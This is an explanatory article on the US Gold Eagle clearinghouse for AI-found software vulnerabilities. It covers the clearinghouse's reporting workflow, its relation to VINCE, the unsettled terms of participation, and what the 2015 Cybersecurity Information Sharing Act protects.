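# Terms of Participation and Legal Questions in Gold Eagle, the US Clearinghouse for AI-Found Software Vulnerabilities

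## What Gold Eagle is and how a vulnerability report passes through it

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with the help of AI. The Treasury Department leads it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Its staff and software take in reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check and rank what remains, and pass the results to people who can fix the software. Companies join voluntarily, and the administration opened the clearinghouse in July 2026 without publishing terms on confidentiality or liability. The official statements on where a company's report will go and who will handle it are short and don't fully agree.

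### Vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. One flaw can affect many products because commercial software makers build on open-source code, and few of them document which pieces they use. After hackers attacked the open-source logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

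Someone who finds a flaw could publish it at once, which alerts users and attackers alike, or tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. Under the usual compromise, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. If the maker doesn't answer, or many makers share the flaw, a third party can step in to coordinate. The best-known coordinator in the United States is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the Department of War sponsors. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client alert that the law firm K&L Gates published on 29 July. In 2020 it moved the work from email to a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CISA also used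 for its own disclosure programme.

AI has upset this arrangement because a model can scan code and write up a plausible flaw far faster than a volunteer can check the report, let alone write a patch. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*, AI tools in May 2026 were flooding CVE, the global database that gives each known vulnerability an identifying number, and lowering the quality of its data. Some of the reports that reach open-source developers are startlingly accurate, but accurate reports make more work for them than false ones.

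Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, described the backlog of unpatched bugs in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a post that followed the launch. She cited the AI developer Anthropic's public dashboard, which showed that software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs, and concluded that finding bugs was never the bottleneck. The delay is dangerous because attackers have the same tools. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), attackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, and the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches arrived on average seven days after the attacks did.

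### The order and the launch

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In section 2(d) he gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", working with whichever AI companies and critical infrastructure operators chose to take part. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (through the head of the National Security Agency) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the head of CISA). Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse has these tasks:

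- to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, so that participants don't all search the same code for the same flaws;
- to discover vulnerabilities, and to validate them, meaning to confirm that a suspected flaw is real;
- to coordinate the fixing of flaws and the distribution of patches, and to decide which come first.

That text includes the word "discovers", so the body Trump ordered is meant to search for flaws itself as well as receive other people's findings. A senior White House official told reporters at the launch that the search would use closed AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

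The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress dated 9 July, gave the clearinghouse's deadline as 2 July and noted that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund it in the 2027 budget. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in a press release on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and officials briefed reporters by telephone. According to the release, the system ran on "existing authorities and resources" and had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. On 14 August, CISA published a fact sheet that remains the most useful official description of how Gold Eagle works.

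The Treasury manages the clearinghouse and CISA helps to run it. The Department of War's role is less clear. The order brought it in through the National Security Agency, and it sponsors SEI, but the White House release assigned it no task of its own. The Treasury leads because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but this choice has drawn criticism. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the government should restaff the agency. Moussouris argued in the same article that disclosure depends on trust, which finders and software makers have built over decades with CERT/CC and CISA but not with the Treasury.

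### Gold Eagle and VINCE

Published accounts disagree about how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. K&L Gates described them as two platforms, with Gold Eagle collecting AI-generated reports and sending selected ones to VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the clearinghouse "works within" VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive's report on the launch called VINCE the core of the programme and the place where anyone could report a flaw. The law firm Steptoe described the opposite order from K&L Gates, with reports entering VINCE first and then moving to Gold Eagle.

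Some of the confusion comes from the press call. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described a platform, built with SEI's support, that would be the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, and also a hub for coordination and dissemination. CyberScoop described the two as one new platform. Both outlets called the hub "VINTS" but expanded the name as Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Since that is VINCE's full name and the two names sound nearly the same over the phone, "VINTS" is almost certainly VINCE.

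CISA's August text mostly settles the matter in favour of K&L Gates. CISA wrote that Gold Eagle "enables ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", so it takes in reports itself. CISA also called it an "additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale", supporting "the core VINCE platform". According to Jamison's summary of the fact sheet in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE. CISA also wrote, "For traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE", a line the law firm Wiley Rein quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). On this evidence, Gold Eagle screens AI-enabled reports before they reach VINCE, and VINCE still accepts traditional reports directly.

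Paul Ruggiero, an editor at SEI, gave a conflicting account in August. He told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself "will ingest AI-scale vulnerability reporting" and then use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC gets them. SEI helped build the intake, so his statement can't be dismissed as a reporter's mistake. The most likely explanation is that SEI used the name VINCE for the whole installation, while CISA used it only for the part where people work on cases. In both accounts, software screens the reports before a human coordinator sees any of them. The name still has some practical importance because it bears on whose system holds a report in its first hours.

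CISA has since changed the second half of this path. On 17 September it opened VINCE-NT (for "New Technology"), which it hosts and manages itself, to replace the VINCE that CERT/CC hosted (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). According to a notice above CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, after 17 November 2026 anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT, where CISA manages all its disclosure cases. People can still contact CERT/CC and use the old portal to get CERT/CC's help, but not CISA's. Most legal commentary on Gold Eagle dates from July to early September and assumes the older arrangement, in which reports went through a university centre.

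### The path of one report

Suppose engineers at a bank, working with an AI model, find a flaw in an open-source library that hundreds of other products contain.

**Scanning.** If deconfliction works, the clearinghouse steers the bank away from code that another participant is already searching. The order and the launch release both include this task, but neither describes a procedure for it. When K&L Gates wrote at the end of July, the administration had issued no guidance on how companies should engage with Gold Eagle. The benefit would be limited anyway, because researchers outside the programme will go on scanning whatever they like. Moussouris argued that the realistic gain is that participants waste less computing time on the same targets.

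**Intake.** CERT/CC's public VINCE form has fields for the product and version, a technical description (with a working demonstration if possible), the conditions an attacker needs, what the attacker gains, and the tools the finder used. The finder may use a pseudonym. CERT/CC passes contact details to the software maker unless the finder objects, and it keeps comments entered in a separate box private. The format of reports to Gold Eagle's own channel can only be inferred. The channel probably takes batches of structured data, since the VINCE form's limit of one attachment of at most 10 MB is poorly suited to machine-scale reporting.

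It is also uncertain who can use that channel. The law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* in August that Gold Eagle was not available for public use, whereas Cybersecurity Dive had reported at the launch that anyone could submit. Both may be right if the public submitted through VINCE and Gold Eagle's channel served organisations that the government had brought in.

**Removal of duplicates.** Two other companies may have found the bank's flaw in the same week. CISA named deduplication as one of Gold Eagle's functions, but the method is documented only for human analysts. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts compare each new finding with existing CVE entries and old cases before they open a new one. It is a slide deck from May by Kendall Bean, who leads the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA's disclosure work. Gold Eagle presumably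 automates the same comparison, which is hard because two AI models can describe the same defect in quite different terms.

**Validation.** A person or program then has to confirm that the flaw exists. CISA lists this function too, and SEI has said that automation and AI do the analysis, but neither has published a standard of proof, such as a demonstration that works on a clean copy of the software. Experts disagree on how useful this step is. Moussouris considers it still largely human work, and notes that Anthropic relies on people to validate the bugs its models find. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. If Lorenc is right, the screening will save maintainers less time than the administration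 expects, and the main problem will be the backlog of real flaws waiting to be fixed.

**Ranking.** CERT/CC and CISA already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by urgency without giving them a numerical score. Gold Eagle probably uses it too, though officials have not said so. Moussouris doubts that a central ranking can be right for everyone. Trump's June order also called for new binding operational directives, which are CISA orders to federal civilian agencies. One of them, BOD 26-04, has four criteria for deciding what to patch first, and Moussouris reads at least two of them as depending on the organisation applying them. A hospital and a bank running the same flawed library may have good reason to patch in a different order.

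**Transfer to VINCE.** A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case. This is the best-documented step in the process, although K&L Gates refers to "select" reports, which leaves unclear what happens to the others. The case presumably now opens in VINCE-NT, which went live on 17 September, because CISA planned to manage all its casework there. People do most of the work from this point, and there are too few of them. Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. By taking its casework in-house, CISA has moved that work to its own staff, which Stamos complained is no longer large enough.

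**Contact with the maker.** An analyst connects the finder with the software maker on the platform and helps them correspond. Bean's slides describe this step as routine, and it predates Gold Eagle by years. For the bank's flaw, the maker may be two volunteers, and the many companies that ship the library also need to hear about the flaw.

In ordinary disclosure, the software's maker writes the fix. Gold Eagle may provide help, as the senior official on the July call described a team of government and industry engineers who would "triage, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities. Officials have not named the engineers or explained how a maintainer would come to accept their code. The same official told The Record that, at the launch, administrators were still creating a way to tell those affected about vulnerabilities without leaks. Lorenc and others thought distribution was the most promising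 part of the plan, because the government can tell the operator of a power plant or water system which fix matters, or what to do when a patch can't be installed.

**Publication.** The last step is a public advisory, which usually describes the flaw and the remedy, but a report may not lead to one. On its form, CERT/CC promises the finder credit "if we publish a document based on this report", and Ruggiero spoke only of "potential" coordinated disclosure. Steptoe therefore overstated the case when it told clients that reported vulnerabilities and suggested fixes are posted publicly on VINCE. CISA has automated part of issuing advisories in VINCE-NT, so those it publishes should appear sooner after the parties agree on a date.

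## Who can take part and what joining commits them to

Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE without joining Gold Eagle. A company that joins coordinates its scanning with others, receives findings, or helps write and install fixes.

No public account up to 3 September 2026 mentions a participation agreement, an eligibility rule or terms of use for Gold Eagle, so it is unknown what a company agrees to when it joins. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, which Wiley Rein's lawyers published that day, mentions contract terms only as a possible protection for participants if the 2015 information-sharing Act doesn't protect them. A company deciding whether to join after that date should first ask the Treasury or CISA whether terms now exist.

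### The three kinds of participant

*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (29 July 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reads the June order as meant for three kinds of participant: companies that run AI models to find flaws, software companies that write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure that install them. One company can be all three, such as a large bank that scans code with Anthropic's Mythos, writes some of its own software and runs payment systems.

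The companies that scan include AI developers and businesses that only use their models. They would give Gold Eagle their findings and, for deconfliction to work, some notice of what they plan to scan. That notice is sensitive, because a bank that lists the code it is checking reveals which software it relies on. In return, these companies would save the cost of scans that someone else has already run, and might get help with software makers who ignore their reports. They would probably have to promise not to scan code that another participant is scanning, and to keep findings confidential until a fix is ready. Officials have announced neither condition.

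Some of them may not be free to hand over what they find. The companies in Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's trusted partners access to Mythos for defensive work, had asked for confidentiality protections in their agreements, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. According to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), Anthropic adapted those protections in May. Partners may now share findings with government agencies, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure norms. So Anthropic's terms shouldn't stop a Mythos user from making a submission, but other contracts might. *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to check for disclosure restrictions in their dealings with customers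 and third parties before they share anything.

Software makers have less choice about being involved. Once someone reports a flaw in a product, an analyst contacts the maker whether or not it has joined. Joining might bring a maker cleaner reports and some help from the engineers officials described in July. In exchange, it might have to commit to writing patches, perhaps by a deadline. Mayer Brown listed as an open question whether makers may warn their own customers about a flaw they learn of through the programme. K&L Gates pointed out that if a company already runs its own disclosure or bug-bounty programme (one that pays outsiders for reports), its timetable for a fix may conflict with Gold Eagle's ranking.

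The administration hasn't made clear which software makers it has in mind. Section 2(d) of the order mentions only the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House added "open-source software partners" in July, but neither text mentions commercial software makers as a group, although hospitals and banks use a lot of commercial software. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, would find it hard to promise a deadline. A White House official told CyberScoop and other outlets that the administration gave these maintainers its "full support", but did not announce any money for them.

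Infrastructure operators would mostly receive information. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could be especially valuable to smaller operators and local governments, which may be unable to find flaws themselves. In section 2(c) of the order, Trump also told CISA to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, without making membership in Gold Eagle a condition.

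An operator that joins might have to promise to install patches within a set time, and perhaps to confirm that it has done so. Mayer Brown said such a promise could be hard to keep because patches are difficult to deliver to equipment in the field, the flawed component often comes from a third party, and system owners have limited resources. For example, a utility that can't take a turbine controller offline until autumn would be unwise to promise to patch it within a week.

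### Who has joined

In its launch release, the White House credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with building the system but did not name them. Charfoos and colleagues wrote on 22 July that the private companies involved were still unknown, and press and law-firm accounts from August and early September did not identify them.

Anthropic is the only company known to have made a public commitment. In its 30 June post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company pledged to participate in the section 2(d) clearinghouse and to give government partners its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) listed Anthropic as an expected participant on that basis. Anthropic did not specify how many findings it would submit, how soon, or on what conditions. It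 is also unclear whether Anthropic's staff or the government's will run Mythos in Gold Eagle's own search for flaws.

The timing of the pledge raises doubt about whether it was voluntary. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users because it couldn't reliably verify who was a foreign national. It published the pledge on the day the government lifted the controls. Anthropic did not describe the pledge as a condition of lifting them, and it pointed to nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing, but refusing would still have been awkward for a company in that position.

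Gold Eagle's membership limits what it can achieve. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August. She thought it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans, which would require no private members. Lorenc expected people who find a flaw to go elsewhere first and turn to the clearinghouse when they know it needs national coordination.

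Finders also have new private alternatives. Moussouris wrote in her post for Luta Security that the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Lorenc of Chainguard said he and the other organisers hoped to work with the government.

Moussouris's objection is convincing for scanning but weaker for duplicate reports. Gold Eagle can stop two companies from scanning the same library only if both join and disclose their plans, but it needs only their reports to notice that they have found the same flaw, and non-members can submit reports too. Companies still have to be willing to report. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about what protections they would get. He was talking about voluntary reports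 in general, and companies may hesitate most over flaws that don't yet have a fix.

### The unsettled terms

Mayer Brown sorted the gaps in the launch announcement into six groups. CISA published its fact sheet about two weeks later. Judging by the accounts in Jamison, Cybersecurity Dive and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA explained what the software does but said very little about the terms of participation.

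| Subject | What was open on 29 July | What CISA added in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | Which AI developers, software makers and operators take part, and which operators see the findings | No names or eligibility rule reported |
| Testing focus | How officials choose software to test, and whether they pass on every flaw in the same way | Partly answered: reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open VINCE cases. Nothing reported on the choice of software |
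| Non-disclosure | How long findings stay among participants, what comes out afterwards, and whether participants may tell customers | No answer reported |
| Programme terms | Whether makers commit to writing patches and operators to installing them | No answer reported |
| Practical challenges | How to handle equipment in the field, third-party components and scarce resources | Little: Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports, which saves some work |
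| Knock-on effects | How Gold Eagle affects other federal programmes and what regulators expect | Answered for disclosure: Gold Eagle supplements existing programmes, and traditional reports still go to VINCE. Nothing reported on regulators |

CISA's fullest answer was about Gold Eagle's relation to VINCE, which has already changed with the move to VINCE-NT. Non-disclosure (including the length of any embargo) and the programme terms, which a company's lawyers would ask about first, were as open in early September as they had been in July.

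Companies can settle a few things themselves in the meantime. *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, advises them to decide who has the authority to report a flaw to Gold Eagle, who answers its alerts, and who approves a fix or a disclosure. It also suggests changing vendor contracts to provide for coordination among several parties when someone makes a report.

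### What "voluntary" means in law

An executive order directs federal officials, and it can put duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In section 2(d), Trump imposed no such duties and told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with industry. Under the order, a company doesn't have to report a flaw it finds, get a licence to keep scanning, or install a patch just because Gold Eagle ranks it as urgent. K&L Gates likewise found no mandatory reporting or licensing, and SC Media described Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate rather than a directive to fix flaws.

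In the Federal Register text, section 3(c) of the order provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. K&L Gates called this a "prohibition on mandatory AI licensing", but the clause is narrower than that phrase may suggest. It applies only to section 3, which deals with access to models and not with vulnerability reports, and it does not affect any power the government has under other laws. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after Trump signed the order.

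Joining Gold Eagle is voluntary, but a company that then signs an agreement is bound by it. Neither the order nor the launch release explains how a participant could leave or withdraw a submission. Participants also keep their duties under other laws. Wiley Rein's lawyers noted that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw is distinct from reporting an active cyber incident, which a company should still report through the existing channels.

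Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its agencies. If a hospital joins and a warning it needed arrives a week late, the hospital has no claim under the order and would need a contract or statute that gave it one.

### How a voluntary practice could harden

Several of the law firms expect companies to face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. K&L Gates told infrastructure operators to watch for "new expectations regarding vulnerability reporting and remediation timelines". Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* refers more vaguely to expectations that "continue to evolve". The idea is that the government sets a standard for itself and recommends it to everyone else, and regulators and customers then ask why a company fell short of it. A plaintiff might ask the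 same in a negligence claim. Some evidence supports this, but most of it concerns how fast companies fix flaws, not whether they join a clearinghouse.

CISA has set the clearest standard. According to Charfoos and colleagues, it now requires federal civilian agencies to fix flaws within 3 to 60 days, depending on severity. These deadlines almost certainly come from BOD 26-04, the directive whose criteria Moussouris criticised. The directive doesn't bind banks, software companies or private hospitals, and joining Gold Eagle wouldn't change that unless they agreed to the same deadlines.

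The new directive still influences private companies. An earlier CISA directive, BOD 22-01, told agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already using. In its public alerts, CISA stated that the directive applied only to federal civilian agencies but added that it "strongly urges all organizations" to give the same flaws priority. Lawyers are now giving companies a similar message about the new directive. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that such directives generally don't apply to private companies but calls them a useful framework for those companies. Charfoos and colleagues advise companies to consider, before joining Gold Eagle, whether they could meet faster patching timelines.

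New York's guidance comes closer to a legal duty. The state's Department of Financial Services has told the firms it regulates, such as banks and insurers licensed in New York, that they "should review vulnerability management timelines" and decide, from updated risk assessments, whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. This is a recommendation, and it sets no specific deadline. But the department's cybersecurity regulation already requires many of those firms to assess their risks and fix vulnerabilities in good time. A bank that ignored the advice and was then attacked through an old flaw would have trouble defending its timetable to an examiner. It wouldn't have to explain staying out of Gold Eagle, because the recommendation doesn't require anyone to join a clearinghouse.

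For government suppliers, the expectation could become enforceable. K&L Gates expects contractors that support federal civilian, defence or national security systems to face new or updated security requirements as a result of the directives that Trump ordered. Such requirements would bind suppliers through their contracts, and suppliers could pass them on to subcontractors. However, K&L Gates cites no clause that requires a supplier to join Gold Eagle or adopt the 3-to-60-day schedule.

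Other software makers have non-binding guidance on how to run a disclosure programme, which the NSA (2026) released with CISA and partner agencies in Japan and the Netherlands two days after the launch. The agencies called such a programme "essential for any supplier" committed to its customers' security and trust. A large customer could still easily copy that sentence into its purchasing requirements.

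These cases make a duty to patch faster fairly likely for banks and government suppliers, and less likely for everyone else. A single national deadline seems unlikely, because New York left the timing to each firm's risk assessment, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", which implies that some flaws will have to wait. The evidence for a coming duty to report flaws to Gold Eagle is much weaker, consisting of little more than K&L Gates's remark about expectations.

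### Early access to unreleased models

AI developers could easily confuse Gold Eagle with a second voluntary scheme that Trump created in the same order. That scheme, set out in section 3, gives the government access to AI models before their release, whereas Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software. K&L Gates wrote in late July that the launch of Gold Eagle did not change section 3's separate deadline of 1 August.

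A classified set of tests first measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government for that decision while the model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one.

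A developer can refuse all of this. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could have gaps in coverage if major developers refused, and that participants might face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. Neither joining Gold Eagle nor agreeing to section 3 commits a developer to the other. Anthropic separately pledged to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them.

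The two schemes may still overlap in practice, because infrastructure companies that get early access to a powerful model as trusted partners are likely to find software flaws with it, and Gold Eagle would be an obvious place to report them. Section 3 makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Section 2(d) contains nothing comparable for vulnerability reports, so a company that submits one has to look to other laws for protection.

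## What the 2015 information-sharing Act protects, and whether a submission qualifies

The main law such a company can rely on is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), sections 1501 to 1510 of Title 6 of the US Code. Congress passed it to encourage companies to share technical information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. At the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior White House official said the Act made the clearinghouse possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record. Congress had set the Act to expire on 30 September 2026, and it protects only sharing done while it is in force.

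The official's claim overstates the law. Trump created Gold Eagle by executive order, and nobody needs the 2015 Act to report a flaw. CERT/CC had already been taking reports for 27 years when Congress passed the Act. The Act matters because it removes several reasons a company's lawyers might give for not reporting a flaw. Most of its protections apply whichever federal agency receives the report, but immunity from lawsuits depends on how the report is sent, and officials have explained very little about how to send one to Gold Eagle.

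### Findings, exploits and patches

The Act covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Anything else in a submission falls outside it.

Section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2024), defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of eight things. These include a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, malicious reconnaissance, the remote control of hacked machines and the harm an incident caused. The section defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control.

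A defensive measure is an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" used on an information system or its data to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Congress excluded measures that break into or substantially harm another party's system without consent.

A confirmed AI finding is clearly an indicator, since the definition does not depend on who or what found the flaw. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) includes the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability in its own product. The guidance has no force of law, but it is a detailed official reading of the Act.

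An unchecked finding is harder to classify. A defensive measure can address a "suspected" vulnerability, but the Act doesn't use that word where it lists vulnerabilities as indicators. The closest phrase there is "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" a vulnerability, which fits strange behaviour in a running system better than a model's unconfirmed report of a flaw in code. On a strict reading, then, a false finding was never an indicator, so the Act never protected it.

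A more generous reading is that an honest report describes something that "could" help an attacker until someone rules it out. This seems more likely to be right, because Congress apparently expected mistakes and told officials to set up procedures for notifying senders whose information turns out not to be an indicator. But the immunity clause does not explicitly cover mistaken reports, so a company that sends unchecked findings is relying on a court to accept the generous reading. This is awkward for Gold Eagle because part of its purpose is to check findings.

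The word "necessary" also limits how much a company can attach. Guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice warned that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or bulk network logs, would probably contain more than indicators. Background counts if the reader needs it to understand the flaw. By the same logic, the relevant function and the conditions that trigger the bug should qualify, but a complete transcript of the model's session probably wouldn't.

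Proof that an attacker can exploit a flaw fits the definition well, because the definition includes methods of exploitation. Working code doesn't in itself disqualify a submission, since the departments' examples include a manufacturer sharing malware from its own network. A short demonstration is easier to defend as "necessary" than a finished attack tool with features for hiding on the victim's machine. The Act does not authorise anyone to test the exploit on a stranger's system.

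A patch is a defensive measure. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* equates the two, describing defensive measures as "remediations". An uninstalled patch should still qualify, even though nobody has yet "applied" it to anything, because the departments' own examples include a signature that a company could load into its intrusion detection system, which has not been applied yet either.

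Scanning plans are the submissions least likely to qualify for protection. A list of the code a company intends to search describes neither a vulnerability nor a way to fix one. A scanning technique might count as a defensive measure because it detects flaws, but a list of targets almost certainly doesn't. If a bank tells the Treasury which libraries it plans to check next month, the Act probably doesn't protect that list, even if it protects the findings that follow.

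### What the company has to do before it shares

Section 1503, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets companies, under certain conditions, share indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read that phrase as overriding conflicting federal and state laws, including state privacy laws.

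The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Reporting a flaw to people who can fix it meets this test. As a contrast, the departments describe a company that names a rival as the victim of an attack to sell its own product. An AI developer that submits findings to get them fixed should therefore be protected, even if it also enjoys the credit. A press release boasting about the same findings would be a separate act with a much weaker claim to protection.

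The company must also use some security control to keep outsiders from getting the information. If it received the finding from someone else, it must respect any lawful restriction the sender placed on sharing or use. This gives an embargo some support in the statute, because a maintainer who breaks a lawful condition on a report isn't sharing in accordance with the Act and can't claim its immunity for the leak.

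Finally, before sharing an indicator, the company must remove anything it knows is personal information about a specific individual or that identifies one, unless the information relates directly to a cybersecurity threat. It can review each report or run a filter designed to remove such information, so the duty is manageable even for thousands of findings. It doesn't have to find details it doesn't know are there. According to the departments, a company that knowingly leaves in unrelated personal information loses immunity and the Act's other protections.

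Vulnerability reports contain more personal information than one might expect. Source files often include a developer's name and email address, and an open-source project's change history records who wrote each line. A model's explanation of a bug may well name the person who introduced it. The exception for threats won't help much, because a cybersecurity threat is an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system, and a flaw that nobody has attacked may involve no such action. The safest course is to remove every contributor's name.

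### Immunity from lawsuits

Under section 1505, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act. Courts must promptly dismiss such cases. To be protected when it shares with the federal government, a company must also use the channel Congress designated or fall under one of two exceptions.

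Section 1501 of the U.S. Code defines "private entity" broadly to include individuals, companies and nonprofit bodies, so a volunteer maintainer qualifies. A city-owned electricity or water utility also qualifies. A county hospital generally doesn't, because the definition covers only those parts of state and local government that provide utility services. The hospital would still have the Act's protection from disclosure and regulatory use.

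The immunity covers only the sharing itself. A software maker that reports a flaw in its own product can still face a customer's lawsuit over the flaw. An operator that receives a report through Gold Eagle is protected for receiving it. On the most natural reading, the channel condition doesn't apply to that operator, because the condition concerns information shared with the government. The Act creates no duty to warn others or to act on information received, but it doesn't cancel duties that other laws create.

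Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* overstates the Act's liability protection. It lists protection for the "deployment of defensive measures" and says that protection for applying measures shared through Gold Eagle will be important. Section 1503 authorises a company to operate a defensive measure on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent, but section 1505 gives immunity only for monitoring and for sharing or receiving information. If a utility installs a patch it got through Gold Eagle and the patch cuts off power to a factory, the utility could argue that the law authorised it to install the patch, but it couldn't have the factory's case dismissed under section 1505.

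### The other protections

The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public request federal records, is simpler. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code requires the government to withhold, "without discretion", indicators and defensive measures that a company shares with it under the 2015 Act. State and local disclosure laws can't force their release either. The exemption applies whichever federal agency receives the information, so a finding sent straight to the Treasury qualifies. It doesn't cover everything in the same file, and the scanning plans discussed above would need protection from some other law.

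The Act also protects legal privilege. If a company's lawyers commissioned a scan, an opponent in a later lawsuit might argue that the company gave up its privilege by showing the results to an agency. Section 1504 blocks that argument for indicators and defensive measures, and it preserves trade secret protection. But it applies only to sharing with the federal government. A company that gives the same material to a software maker or a university has to rely on the ordinary rules of privilege. A company should also leave its lawyers' memos out of the submission, since describing a flaw doesn't require a legal opinion.

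The government must also treat a submission as the sender's commercial, financial and proprietary information, but only if the sender, or someone acting with its written authority, designates it that way. A submission form without a box for this would have a small defect, though a company could still put the designation in the text of its report.

The antitrust exemption concerns dealings between companies. Under section 1503, private entities don't violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by giving each other assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Assistance is a wider category than indicators, so it may cover some of the scanning coordination that the rest of the Act leaves out. For example, two banks that agree to check different parts of a software library they both use seem to be exempt.

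Two security firms that sell scanning services would face more antitrust risk. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice note that the exemption doesn't permit competitors to allocate a market, or to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive planning. If the firms divide up code that customers pay them to examine, they could come close to allocating a market. The risk is probably modest as long as Gold Eagle's staff assign the targets and the firms don't discuss customers or prices. Federal antitrust officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise concerns.

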